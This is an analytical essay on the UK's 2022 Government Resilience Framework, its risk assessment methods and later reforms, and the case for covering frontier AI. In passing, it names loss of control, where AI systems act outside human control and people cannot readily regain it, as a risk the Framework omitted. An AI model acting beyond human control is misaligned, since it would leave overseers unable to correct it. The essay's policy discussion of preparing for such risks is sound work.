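# The UK Government Resilience Framework of 2022 and the case for extending it to frontier AI

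## How the UK assesses national risks and what the 2022 Framework changed

The UK Government Resilience Framework is a policy paper on how the United Kingdom prepares for emergencies. The Cabinet Office, the central department that coordinates emergency planning and response, published it on 19 December 2022 as a plan running to 2030. It covers what British officials call civil contingencies, which are events that could seriously harm or disrupt ordinary life, such as floods, power cuts, terrorist attacks and pandemics. Most of the text concerns who assesses risks, which department is responsible for each one, how local responders get information and training, and what central government does when a crisis affects several departments.

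The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the 2022 Framework. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent UK think tank, works on extreme risks, meaning catastrophes on a global scale, up to human extinction. It called the Framework "a promising step" but short of the "fundamental step change" it wanted, and thought the Framework gave too little attention to AI and biology. Judging by the Framework's design, the government could reply that it meant to strengthen the system for every risk at once, and that work on particular risks belonged elsewhere. Whether that reply holds for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) depends largely on how the system handles risks in general.

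### From a department's worst case to a public register

The government's main tool for assessing the most serious risks to the UK is the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which dates from the early 2000s. Officials identify the risks by consulting departments, the devolved administrations in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, government scientists and people outside government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), they aim for a representative set of risks rather than a complete one, so that planners who are ready for the consequences of the listed risks are also ready for similar consequences from an unlisted cause.

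Every risk has a lead government department, which writes the risk assessment. The department must also ensure that adequate plans and capabilities exist to identify the risk, prevent it, respond to it and recover from it.

The assessment starts with a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. In an NSRA text that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, officials asked risk owners for a "challenging yet plausible" version, backed by intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. They wanted the risks to be comparable, because the ranking would mean nothing if one department submitted its best case and another its worst. The rule works well for floods, where there are long river records to draw on. It is harder to apply to something that has never happened, because the evidence needed to tell a plausible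 worst case from a far-fetched one is missing.

Next comes likelihood. The department estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once within a set window, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks. The shorter window reflects how quickly malicious threats change. For a storm or an industrial accident the department works from data and modelling. For an attack, analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the target, then turn those judgements into a single percentage, so that an attack and a storm can sit on the same chart. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out the current scales:

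| Score | Likelihood within the window | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic |

Each boundary is five times the one below it. The top band starts as low as 25% because everything in the NSRA is a fairly unlikely event. With two time windows, risks with the same likelihood score can differ by more than a factor of two in their annual probability. If the chance is constant from year to year, a score of 4 means roughly 1–6% a year for a natural hazard and roughly 2.5–13% a year for a terrorist attack.

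Impact covers harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, public behaviour and the UK's international position. Under the method the Cabinet Office described in 2023, officials give each kind of harm a score from 0 to 5 for its scope, scale and duration, then combine the scores into one overall figure. They mainly count harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad. Each score also has a confidence rating, shown on the published charts as lines extending from each risk's dot.

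Panels drawn from industry, academia, charities, local bodies and government then challenge the scores. They look for inconsistencies and missing information, and point out where the uncertainty lies, but the department that owns the risk remains responsible for assessing it. The assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022 drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*.

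The results go into the NSRA and then into its public version, the National Risk Register (NRR). The government first published a register in 2008, but the 2023 edition was the first to follow the structure and content of the classified assessment. Some sensitive risks still appear only in groups, with each group plotted at the average of its members' scores. In 2025, officials switched to reassessing individual risks as often as the evidence required, according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 with 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. Local resilience forums, the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that do much of the planning, use the national assessments to write registers for their own areas.

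### The pandemic entry, worked through

In the 2026 register, a pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The likelihood score means the government puts the chance of its worst-case scenario at between 5% and 25% over five years. The scenario covers new pathogens, including the unknown one that the World Health Organization calls "disease X", and assumes that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms.

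In its online register, the Cabinet Office added details of the scenario's severity. The disease is respiratory and spreads unmitigated, 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care, 2.5% of cases die, and the emergency stage lasts at least nine months. In a country of about 67 million people, those assumptions imply about 33 million ill, 1.3 million needing a hospital bed and more than 800,000 dead. Hospitals can compare these figures with the number of beds they have, and supermarket chains can work out how they would operate with much of their staff at home. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) now applies much the same method to other health hazards.

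The example also shows that the scale can't separate the most severe risks from one another, because impact scores stop at 5. On the UK Government's 2026 chart, the pandemic is in the same square as a failure of water infrastructure, whose impact score officials recently raised to 5 after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. Both would be national disasters, but the chart alone doesn't show which of them might kill several hundred thousand people. An event that threatened human survival would also score 5.

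### Acute and chronic risks

Every risk scored in the register is acute, meaning a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The Framework gives money laundering and antimicrobial resistance (the evolution of infections that survive treatment) as examples.

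The NSRA used to cover both acute and chronic risks. The government came to think that a single process measured them unequally and that they needed different planning, which seems right, if incomplete. A flood requires pumps and boats within hours, while climate change requires decades of policy. Officials therefore removed chronic risks from the 2022 NSRA, and the 2023 register also left them out. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) replaced that coverage with 26 risks under seven themes. It did not appear until July 2025, nearly three years after officials had finished the assessment that dropped chronic risks.

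The categories overlap because chronic risks can make acute ones more likely or more severe. Climate change makes floods more frequent, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked on the secondary infections. Since the 2026 edition, risk owners have had to show how chronic risks affect their acute ones. The classification still matters in practice, because an acute risk gets a scenario, a pair of scores and a list of the capabilities responders would need, while a chronic risk gets slower policy work under a separate method. The UK Government's 2026 guide lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, which is reasonable for gradual effects but awkward for a sudden AI incident.

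### What COVID-19 exposed

In the Framework, the UK Government attributes its problems in 2020 mostly to how it had assigned responsibility for pandemic risk. Officials had known for years that pandemic influenza was a serious risk, but they treated it as a health emergency, so there was little planning outside the health care sector. When COVID-19 affected every part of the economy and society, a single part of government struggled to lead the response.

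The national risk assessment listed a pandemic, but its scenario was flawed, so not all of the failure came afterwards. The Cabinet Office has acknowledged that earlier registers assumed an influenza-like illness, on the theory that a flu plan would largely work for any disease spread by the respiratory route. Officials have since rewritten the scenario as a generic pandemic and added a measure of how far a crisis would damage the government's own ability to deliver services.

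Despite COVID-19, the government kept the lead department model. It judged that the model worked in the vast majority of cases and described its reform as "not a radical change". It promised to clarify who does what for every NSRA risk, with the possibility of new roles for a small number of complex or catastrophic ones. According to the UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update*, it has since worked with departments to refresh the governance of each catastrophic risk, in some cases through co-chaired risk boards. "Catastrophic" here means extreme, widespread or prolonged harm to the UK, and much of what the term covers would be small next to the global catastrophes that CLTR has in mind.

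### From a promised strategy to a framework

In March 2021 the Integrated Review, the government's overall statement of security, defence, development and foreign policy, promised a new resilience strategy, which became the Framework. A public call for evidence in July drew almost 400 submissions, and officials consulted more than 1,000 people and organisations at a series of events. Their published list of evidence includes two 2021 reports on extreme risks, CLTR's *Future Proof* and a House of Lords committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*.

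The government restructured the Cabinet Office's resilience teams in September 2022, according to its first progress update (UK Government, 2023), and published the Framework three months later. Oliver Dowden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster and the minister responsible for resilience at the Cabinet Office, told the House of Commons that the Framework delivered on the Integrated Review's commitment (Dowden, 2022). The text is more modest. In it, the government called the Framework the "first articulation" of a strategic approach and "just the starting point". On funding, for instance, the government promised to agree a definition of resilience activity, map existing capabilities against it, and then track what departments spend.

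The Framework has three principles: government and everyone else should share an understanding of the risks, prevention should come before cure wherever possible, and resilience is a "whole of society" endeavour that includes businesses, charities and households. To support the second principle, the government said that every £1 the Environment Agency spent advising on flood risk in planning applications saved £12 in later damage, and that foot-and-mouth disease cost about £8 billion in 2001 but only £150 million in 2007. The foot-and-mouth example is an odd choice, because the outbreak still happened in 2007 and the government credited the saving to a better response.

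The commitments fall under six themes: risk, responsibilities and accountability, partnerships, communities, investment, and skills. The most concrete changes were in central government. The UK Government's *Government to strengthen national resilience* (2022), released alongside the Framework, announced that a new Resilience Directorate in the Cabinet Office would work on long-term prevention and preparation, while a separate COBR Unit (after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet in a crisis) handled emergencies. Dowden was to chair a new sub-committee of the National Security Council on resilience. The government would also make an annual statement to Parliament on current risks and its own performance.

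A new Head of Resilience would guide good practice, encourage departments to meet standards and test their planning. The holder was not to "duplicate or cut across" the responsibilities of lead departments or existing senior officials. The Head of Resilience could therefore advise and scrutinise a department that planned badly, but the Framework gave the holder no power to overrule it.

The government promised to subject the NSRA to more outside challenge, to use several scenarios for a risk where one would mislead planners, and to assess some risks over five years instead of the usual two. It later adopted the five-year window for all non-malicious risks. This is an improvement, but five years is still short for a danger that builds slowly. For longer horizons, the Framework pointed to separate foresight work at the Government Office for Science.

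The government planned to build a UK Resilience Academy out of the Emergency Planning College and to revive the National Exercising Programme, which tests emergency plans through rehearsals. Exercises had previously dealt with accidents and natural events, and would now include hostile acts by other states. The government also wanted resilience standards for businesses by 2030, most of them voluntary, and would consider regulation only for the highest-priority sectors and risks.

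### Capabilities for every risk

The Framework's most important choice for AI, made in only a few lines, was to cover capabilities that serve many risks, such as evacuation, shelter and the emergency services. It left work on particular risks, such as providing equipment for pumping flood water, to other programmes across government. Major fires, terrorist attacks and floods can all produce mass casualties, so a health service that can treat mass casualties is better prepared for each of them.

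No assessment will foresee every risk, but preparing for consequences gives a country some protection against causes it did not foresee. Because shared capabilities get used, they also stay in working order and are easier to justify in a budget than a specialised plan for an event that may never happen.

Shared capabilities, such as ambulances and shelters, are mostly for response, while prevention tends to be specific to each risk. Planning rules that keep houses off flood plains do nothing about a pathogen, and the security of a power grid has little to do with how an AI developer tests a model before release. In a short history at the back of the Framework, the government identified the key deficiency of earlier approaches as their inability to get ahead of problems and "tackle them at source". The Framework made prevention a principle but left most of the means of prevention to other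 documents. Prevention therefore depends on the quality of the programme for each risk, and a risk without a programme is left with the shared response capabilities.

### What the Framework contains on AI and biology

A search of the Framework's full text finds only passing references to AI. It mentions machine learning as a tool for government analysts at the National Situation Centre, the Cabinet Office's data hub for crises, where officials hoped to use it to link datasets and perhaps one day build digital replicas of real systems. "Rapid technological change" appears in two lists, once in Dowden's foreword, next to geopolitics and climate, and once among the forces behind chronic vulnerabilities that the NSRA should take into account. A passage on investment treats emerging technologies as worth funding. The Framework does not discuss accidents involving AI systems, people using them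 to cause mass harm, or loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

The Framework gives AI little attention partly because it does not go through the NSRA risk by risk and mentions many serious risks only briefly. But the government did list the programmes that would address particular risks alongside the Framework, including those on net zero and energy security, climate adaptation, supply chains and cyber security. The list omits the National AI Strategy, which the government had published in 2021. AI developers also fell outside the 13 sectors then counted as critical national infrastructure, the part of the private sector on which the Framework places the greatest demands.

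The Framework covers biological risks at greater length, but in scattered passages. It gives the "widespread dispersal of a biological agent" as one of three examples of a catastrophic risk and antimicrobial resistance as an example of a chronic one, and it includes disease outbreaks in its definition of resilience. It also describes a £25 million government contribution to a World Bank fund for pandemic preparedness and the 100 Days Mission, which the government began during its 2021 presidency of the G7 to have safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. It mentions COVID-19 throughout, mostly for lessons on data, staffing and leadership. It does not mention engineered pathogens or laboratory accidents, and the word "biosecurity" appears only in the title of a parliamentary report.

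The Framework's omission of AI was more serious than its thin treatment of pandemics. A pandemic already had a scenario, a score and an owner, so substantial arrangements remained in place outside the Framework. An official who consulted the Framework in December 2022 to find out who was preparing for an AI emergency would have found no programme.

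## What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asked for

CLTR had proposed a modest programme for AI eighteen months earlier. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) listed measures that the government could take within a year and gave costs where possible. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had written a book on threats to human survival, and Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther led CLTR. The report concentrated on AI and biology because policymakers gave them much less attention than climate change or nuclear weapons.

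In AI, they worried about future systems with human-level abilities whose goals conflict with people's, and also about the widespread use of systems that already existed. In biology, they stressed weapons and laboratory leaks, which they thought could do more harm than COVID-19. Their main proposals were:

| Area | Proposal | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Track progress in AI research and improve foresight | £600,000 a year |
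| AI | Bring technical specialists into government through a fellowship scheme | £1.5 million a year |
| AI | Stress-test the security of computer and AI systems throughout their working lives | £200,000 a year |
| AI | Provide free computing power for AI safety research and socially useful projects | £35 million a year |
| AI | Keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications | not given |
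| AI | Update the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons | not given |
| Biology | Make one body responsible for preparing for every kind of biological threat | £1 million a year |
| Biology | Offer a prize for clinical metagenomics, which identifies a pathogen by sequencing all the genetic material in a patient's sample | £3 million once |
| Biology | Set up a Biosecurity Leadership Council and appoint an officer to link scientists with security officials | £1 million a year |
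| Biology | Screen all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens and regulate the machines that do it | not given |

In 2021 CLTR's programme for AI was mostly about what the government itself knew and how it used the technology. Leaving out the computing power, the priced AI measures come to £2.3 million a year. They would have given the government more people who understood AI and earlier notice of new capabilities. None would have set rules for the companies developing AI, although the biology list included regulation of DNA synthesis machines. Hiring specialists first makes sense if a government lacks the staff to write good rules.

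Ord and Mercer made the case again in 2022 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a Cambridge University research centre on existential risk. Their paper for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, followed the government's 2021 call for evidence and addressed the strategy that officials were then drafting. They asked the government to create a National Centre for Biosecurity and to build on its National AI Strategy by tracking progress better and hiring more technical experts. Each request took up one sentence, and they gave much more space to changing how the government manages risks of every kind.

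### Three lines of defence

The Centre wanted a model that came from business. Banks and other large firms often separate the managers who are responsible for a risk from the people who oversee them, and have independent auditors check both. Ord (2021) adapted this arrangement to government in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk Management*.

Departments would be the first line of defence, managing their own risks as before with help from eight new units of two to six civil servants each. An AI unit in the business department would follow AI progress and safety research. A biological unit in the health department would cover weapons and other threats besides natural pandemics. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's written evidence to a House of Lords committee, put the running costs at about £260,000 a year for the AI unit and £514,000 for the biological one.

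The second line would be a Chief Risk Officer with a supporting office. The officer could assign a risk to a minister, judge whether the department's plan was good enough and hold the minister to account for it. The officer would not need to be an expert on pathogens or AI, just as a conductor is not expected to play the solos (a comparison from the 2022 paper).

A National Extreme Risks Institute, with a staff of 13, would form the third line. It would sit outside government as a separate legal entity, raise some of its own money, and audit how well the government managed extreme risks. The three lines would cost £4.12 million a year, and Ord proposed another £4.14 million for the officer to spend on the first improvements.

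For AI, the most useful part of Ord's scheme would have been the Chief Risk Officer's power to assign risks. The officer could have told a named minister to produce the plan for AI emergencies that the Framework lacked. The AI unit would then have drafted the plan, the officer's staff would have checked it, and the institute would have audited the result.

Ord's evidence that government needed outside checks came largely from research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, affiliates of the Cambridge centre. They found no set process for making sure that departments' plans were adequate. The 2017 risk register had estimated that an emerging infectious disease could kill up to 100 people, and the pandemic influenza strategy contained no plan for a lockdown. Ord added that officials did not list volcanic ash as a national risk until 2012, after Icelandic eruptions had disrupted the UK, although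 good evidence of the danger dated from the 1700s.

These are real failures, but an auditor might not have caught them. Before COVID-19, an international index ranked the UK second for health security, and the official in charge of civil contingencies later recalled "absolute consensus" that a pandemic would mean influenza. An institute that recruited from the same pool of experts might well have agreed. The third line is useful only if its staff are willing to doubt what everyone else in the field believes.

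Ord's design also had the institute send its recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, whose work it was supposed to audit, which was a weakness. Ord tried to compensate by making the officer answer to both the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, and a committee chaired by the institute's head. By the end of 2022, CLTR was instead citing as a model the Climate Change Committee, a body set up by law that advises from outside government and reports to Parliament. This is a better model because ministers would find it harder to ignore criticism that Parliament had already seen.

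### The Lords committee and the government's reply

In December 2021, after hearing 85 witnesses, the House of Lords committee that had received Ord's evidence published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The committee called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, at arm's length from ministers and headed by a Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, monitor departments and audit their plans, whereas Ord had wanted oversight and audit kept separate.

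Some witnesses suggested a dedicated emergency planning agency or a minister for resilience, but the committee doubted that either would get the government to invest in preparing for unlikely disasters. It quoted Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, who said that such a minister would be short of money and never have the rank to make the Chancellor spend on something that wasn't happening. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, specialists in communicating risk, pointed out that any one disaster is unlikely to occur during a given government's term, so no government has much incentive to prepare for it.

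The committee's support for a Chief Risk Officer corroborates CLTR's case less strongly than it appears to, because two of its twelve members, Lord Browne and Lord Rees, had endorsed *Future Proof* in its opening pages, as had Letwin. Rees had also co-founded the Cambridge centre. But witnesses from other fields, including the nuclear industry, also wanted an independent body, so support for the idea extended beyond CLTR's circle.

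The committee was closer to the government on how to handle unpredictable risks. Members thought general resilience was the right response and wanted the NSRA organised around common consequences, with a shorter list of very severe risks that needed special plans. CLTR's case for dedicated work on AI fits that shorter list, but the committee put general preparation first.

In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), ministers rejected two recommendations outright: a legal duty on infrastructure operators to publish audited continuity plans, and pay for volunteers who missed work. They accepted a yearly parliamentary debate on the NSRA and a new Biological Security Strategy. They put off a decision on the Chief Risk Officer and the new office until after a review of crisis capabilities and the COVID-19 inquiry.

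Ministers said they worried that a new post could make the people closest to a risk feel less responsible for it. This can happen, because a department may look less hard for flaws in its plan if it expects someone else to find them. Ministers also defended shared capabilities as partial protection against unforeseen risks.

In January 2023, a minister told the Lords that the government had accepted nearly all of the recommendations in whole or in part, as Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records. That may be fair as a count, but the Framework, published a month earlier, included neither a Chief Risk Officer nor the independent office that the committee had relied on for many of its other proposals.

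### CLTR's response to the Framework

CLTR replied within days of the Framework's publication. In its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, it praised the new Head of Resilience, the Resilience Directorate, the annual statement to Parliament and the promise of a clear owner for every risk. It also welcomed the plan to track spending on resilience across departments. It then named six areas for further work:

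1. Governance: separate the people who own risks from those who oversee and audit them.
2. Assessment and budget: examine how vulnerable the country is to each risk, give every gap an owner and a deadline, and explain where the money will come from.
3. Time horizons: assess chronic catastrophic and existential risks over 15–25 years, perhaps in a separate register.
4. Extreme risks: give AI, climate and biosecurity more prominence.
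5. Adaptation: aim to come out of a crisis stronger than before, and keep the register up to date as new risks emerge.
6. International work: press for a multilateral forum on extreme global risks.

CLTR thought the Head of Resilience could become a Chief Risk Officer if given real powers. The officer would report to the chair of an independent institute and to the chair of the new National Security Council sub-committee, who would ideally be the Prime Minister. But Dowden was to chair the sub-committee, and the Framework barred the Head of Resilience from interfering with departments.

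The government set that limit because departments hold the expertise and the working relationships. That is a good reason to let the health department write the pandemic plan, since nobody in the Cabinet Office knows the hospitals as well, but a weaker reason to let it make the final decision on whether the plan is good enough, because people tend to judge their own work kindly.

CLTR's complaint about AI was two sentences long. CLTR wanted the government to give all three subjects the weight that the Cabinet Office had proposed in July 2021, when the government opened its call for evidence. It expected them to need sustained work on prevention and preparedness. Penny Mordaunt, then the minister responsible, had spoken at the opening of the need to understand "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters", and named the Future of Humanity Institute as a group whose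 work the government should follow.

CLTR's complaint is strongest on AI, the only one of its three subjects in Mordaunt's remark. A minister had singled out AI at the start of the process, but the finished Framework did not discuss it as a risk. However, Mordaunt had promised only to understand the question, not to set up a programme, and CLTR did not say what a section on AI should have contained. An official who agreed with the complaint would have had to go back to *Future Proof* for proposals.

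### How far ahead to look

CLTR's third request, for horizons of 15–25 years, continued a debate from the Lords inquiry. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, defended the two-year window then in use, arguing that officials can describe a risk in more detail over a short period. Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The House of Lords committee recommended five years as standard, with an additional 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely and especially serious risks.

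If an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The figures below illustrate this and do not describe any actual risk. The numbers in brackets are likelihood scores on the government's current scale.

| Annual chance | 2 years | 5 years | 15 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 2.0% (3) | 4.9% (3) | 14% (4) | 22% (4) |
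| 0.1% every year | just under 0.2% (1) | 0.5% (2) | 1.5% (3) | 2.5% (3) |
| 0.1% in the first year, rising by 0.1 points a year | 0.3% (2) | 1.5% (3) | 11% (4) | 28% (5) |

A risk with a steady 1% annual chance still scores 3, though only just, when the window grows from two years to five. With a 25-year window, it scores 4. The higher score may not support CLTR, because a longer window raises the likelihood of every other risk as well. Over 25 years, any risk with an annual chance above about 1.1% would fall in the top band. Officials would have to redraw the bands, and the steady risks would then rank in the same order as before.

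The third row is a better argument for long horizons. The growing risk is about one-seventh as likely as the steady 1% risk over two years, but more likely over 25. A government that looks only a few years ahead will rank such a risk low while prevention is still cheap. Anyone who expects AI systems to become steadily more capable has reason to treat AI as a growing risk.

Ministers partly agreed. They accepted assessment windows of up to five years where appropriate, but said that assessments of malicious risks became unacceptably uncertain beyond two years. Under that rule, officials would assess an AI accident over five years and a terrorist's use of AI over two, even if the same advance in AI made both more likely.

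For an event without precedent, officials have to base the annual figure on judgement, and experts' judgements vary widely. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If the AI risk is spread evenly over the century, which is a simplification, it comes to roughly 0.1% a year, as in the second row of the table. A risk of that size would score 2 when assessed over five years and 3 over 25.

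Ord called these rough personal estimates and expected other experts to differ. Someone who thought the AI risk was ten times smaller would give it a score of 1 over five years and 2 over 25 years. That disagreement therefore changes the score as much as extending the period from five years to 25 does. The Lords committee thought that uncertainty of a factor of ten or more was common for hard-to-quantify risks.

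CLTR's request for vulnerability assessments avoids part of this problem. Officials would assess how strong the existing safeguards are, how quickly the event would unfold and how much control the UK has over its source, none of which requires estimating a probability. The Lords committee wanted a chart of impact against vulnerability alongside the usual one, and ministers agreed to consider a more focused approach. Someone would still have to decide which unprecedented events are plausible enough to assess.

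### The argument before Parliament in 2023

The government updated the Integrated Review in March 2023. In its *Response to the 'Integrated Review Refresh 2023'* (2023), CLTR said the update gave extreme risks even less attention and had dropped the earlier review's reference to low-probability, catastrophic events. CLTR also objected that the government consistently presented AI as an opportunity for innovation, and asked it to recognise AI as a risk too. The response highlighted disinformation, cyber attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, but did not mention loss of control.

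Two weeks later, James Ginns, CLTR's head of risk management policy, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which is made up of MPs and peers. He described the Framework as a step in the right direction that fell short on governance, according to the transcript, *UK Resilience* (2023). For a risk such as a new pathogen, he said, someone with real power outside the department responsible for the risk should oversee its work, and independent experts answerable to Parliament should scrutinise both the department and its overseer.

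Ginns also asked for an NSRA horizon of at least 15 years and a log of emerging risks, and warned against putting chronic risks in a secondary register. Three months earlier, CLTR had suggested that long-term extreme risks might need a separate register. Both positions are defensible, because a separate register allows a method suited to those risks but is easier for busy ministers to overlook. Ginns welcomed the split between the Resilience Directorate and the COBR Unit, since emergencies had tended to displace longer-term work.

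AI hardly came up. Ginns did not mention it, one witness recommended it as a tool for spotting hostile activity, and another referred to AI-powered bots spreading extremism. At this stage, CLTR mainly asked Parliament for better risk management in general, which it expected to help with AI as well as other risks.

Lord Harris, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission and had also endorsed *Future Proof*, accepted that lead departments had the necessary knowledge. But he thought they could be too close to the industries they dealt with, and wanted someone at the centre of government to check their work. He also passed on Letwin's proposal for a National Resilience Act, modelled on the Climate Change Act, with its own statutory committee.

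The committee raised the governance question in its *Correspondence to the Deputy Prime Minister* (2023) of 14 June, addressed to Dowden, who by then also held that title. According to Hall (2023), in the trade publication Continuity Central, members asked why the government had not introduced the three lines of defence that the committee had recommended. The government replied on 10 July in the *Response from the Deputy Prime Minister* (2023). In the passage Hall quotes, it said its task differed materially from a company's because it had to deal with "risks to the nation at large". It would keep the lead department model, with support and challenge from the Cabinet Office.

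Hall, who used to run the business network Resilience First, was unconvinced, pointing out that large companies operate much of the country's infrastructure and face many of the same threats. The government's distinction partly justifies rejecting a Chief Risk Officer. A company's chief executive can order any manager to fix a problem, whereas ministers answer to Parliament for their own departments, and an official who assigned them duties would blur that responsibility. The distinction is a much weaker reason to reject an independent institute. The National Audit Office already examines departments' spending from outside, the Climate Change Committee does similar work on climate policy, and neither takes decisions away from ministers.

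## What happened to the central machinery and to biological security

On 4 December 2023, five months after declining to adopt the three lines of defence, the government published its first progress update on the Framework. Dowden gave the first of the promised annual statements to Parliament the same day. By then the government had appointed a Head of Resilience, restarted the National Exercising Programme and published a new list of the departments that lead on each type of emergency. It had also set up a Catastrophic Impact Programme to settle who owned the highest-impact risks, and planned to bring outside experts into the NSRA more systematically.

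In its *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* (2023), CLTR welcomed several commitments that "largely reflect our recommendations in December". But the Framework had already promised to revive the exercises, clarify responsibility for catastrophic risks and open the NSRA to more outside challenge, so CLTR's response to the Framework can't have been the source of those promises, although its earlier reports may have helped.

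CLTR still wanted a Chief Risk Officer and an independent institute, set up by statute and reporting to Parliament. It also asked officials to assess the country's vulnerability to acute risks and to score chronic ones. None of its five remaining requests concerned AI, which it mentioned only when praising the government for hosting the AI Safety Summit that November.

### The COVID-19 Inquiry asks for more

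The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, published its Module 1 report on preparedness on 18 July 2024 and called for "fundamental reform" of civil emergency planning. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, the report found that better processes might have prevented some of the pandemic's financial cost and human harm. The pandemic had involved more than 235,000 deaths by the end of 2023.

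CLTR wanted someone to oversee the lead departments, but Hallett went further. She wanted to abolish the lead department model for "whole-system" emergencies, which affect every part of government and society, and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. She also asked officials to stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and to assess long-term risks alongside short-term ones. Her other proposal of most interest to CLTR was an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and assess it. She called this the "most important" of her ten recommendations (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

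In its January 2025 response, the UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with the Inquiry but kept the lead departments and gave the Cabinet Office a larger role beside them. Cabinet Office officials have since written a central plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when their department would take over the response. By July, the Cabinet Office was co-leading every whole-system risk, according to the UK Government (2025) update on the Module 1 recommendations.

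This is a substantial change from 2022, when the Framework told the Head of Resilience not to cut across departments, but it is not the change CLTR wanted. The government strengthened the centre by making it a part-owner of the risk. An overseer who helps to write a plan shares the blame if the plan is bad, and so has less reason to look for its faults, which leaves somebody else to check it.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), Hallett pressed again for the statutory body and repeated that she had found "significant flaws" in the lead department model. Pat McFadden, then the Chancellor of the Duchy, replied on 4 April that a review of resilience would decide how to bring in more independent scrutiny (Cabinet Office, *CDL letter to Baroness Hallett*, 2025).

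The review led to the Resilience Action Plan of 8 July 2025, in which the UK Government (2025) refused to create the body. It said that it had to remain responsible for delivering its own plans and "can not outsource this role to an external body". That is a poor answer to Hallett's proposal, because the body would have provided "independent, strategic advice" that ministers could reject (her wording is reproduced in the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) progress update). The government's better argument was that the National Audit Office, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the NSRA's expert panels already scrutinised it, but it also accepted that it needed more scrutiny.

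### Expert panels and a merged directorate

The government offered new expert panels instead. Each panel, chaired by someone from outside government, would read the plans for one whole-system risk, interview the officials responsible and recommend improvements. The government would publish the findings and its response, except where classified. Over time the panels would cover all the whole-system risks in the NSRA.

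In principle, the panels would do much of what CLTR wanted from an institute. But the Cabinet Office co-leads the planning that the panels are meant to check, and it also decides when to have them convened through the UK Resilience Academy. The panels have no basis in statute, so a minister who disliked their findings could stop commissioning panels.

They are also late. The government said they would start work in April 2026, but the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), describes a pilot held in December 2025 and says officials were still refining the process before launching the full programme.

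In 2023, ministers rejected the three lines of defence on the grounds that government was not like a company. Two years later, in the Action Plan, the UK Government said that its own system followed the "industry standard model", in which departments check themselves, system leaders check the departments, and internal auditors provide a third tier of checks. It admitted that it had only begun work on the third tier, and promised to strengthen it with red teams, groups who look for weaknesses in a plan by attacking it. In 2026, a red team challenged the government's internal assessment of its 23 emergency response capabilities. Ministers have therefore come to accept most of the model, but with auditors inside government, whereas CLTR wanted outsiders who answer to Parliament.

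In 2025 the government reversed one of the Framework's main reforms by merging the Resilience Directorate and the COBR Unit into a single COBR Directorate. In its 2023 update, it had said that separating them created "more stability and capacity for both tasks". The Cabinet Office said the merger would support "a pivot to practical delivery". A merged team can apply the lessons of a crisis directly to its planning, but emergencies may displace longer-term work. CLTR's James Ginns had welcomed the split because of that danger.

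In the year to July 2026, the government used its central crisis structures for two terrorist attacks, three winter storms, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, record June heat and the effects of war in the Middle East. During the same year, new guidance on what lead departments must do was delayed from the end of 2025 to autumn 2026. Critics of the merger would have predicted the delays to the guidance and the panels, but these delays don't prove that the merger was a mistake.

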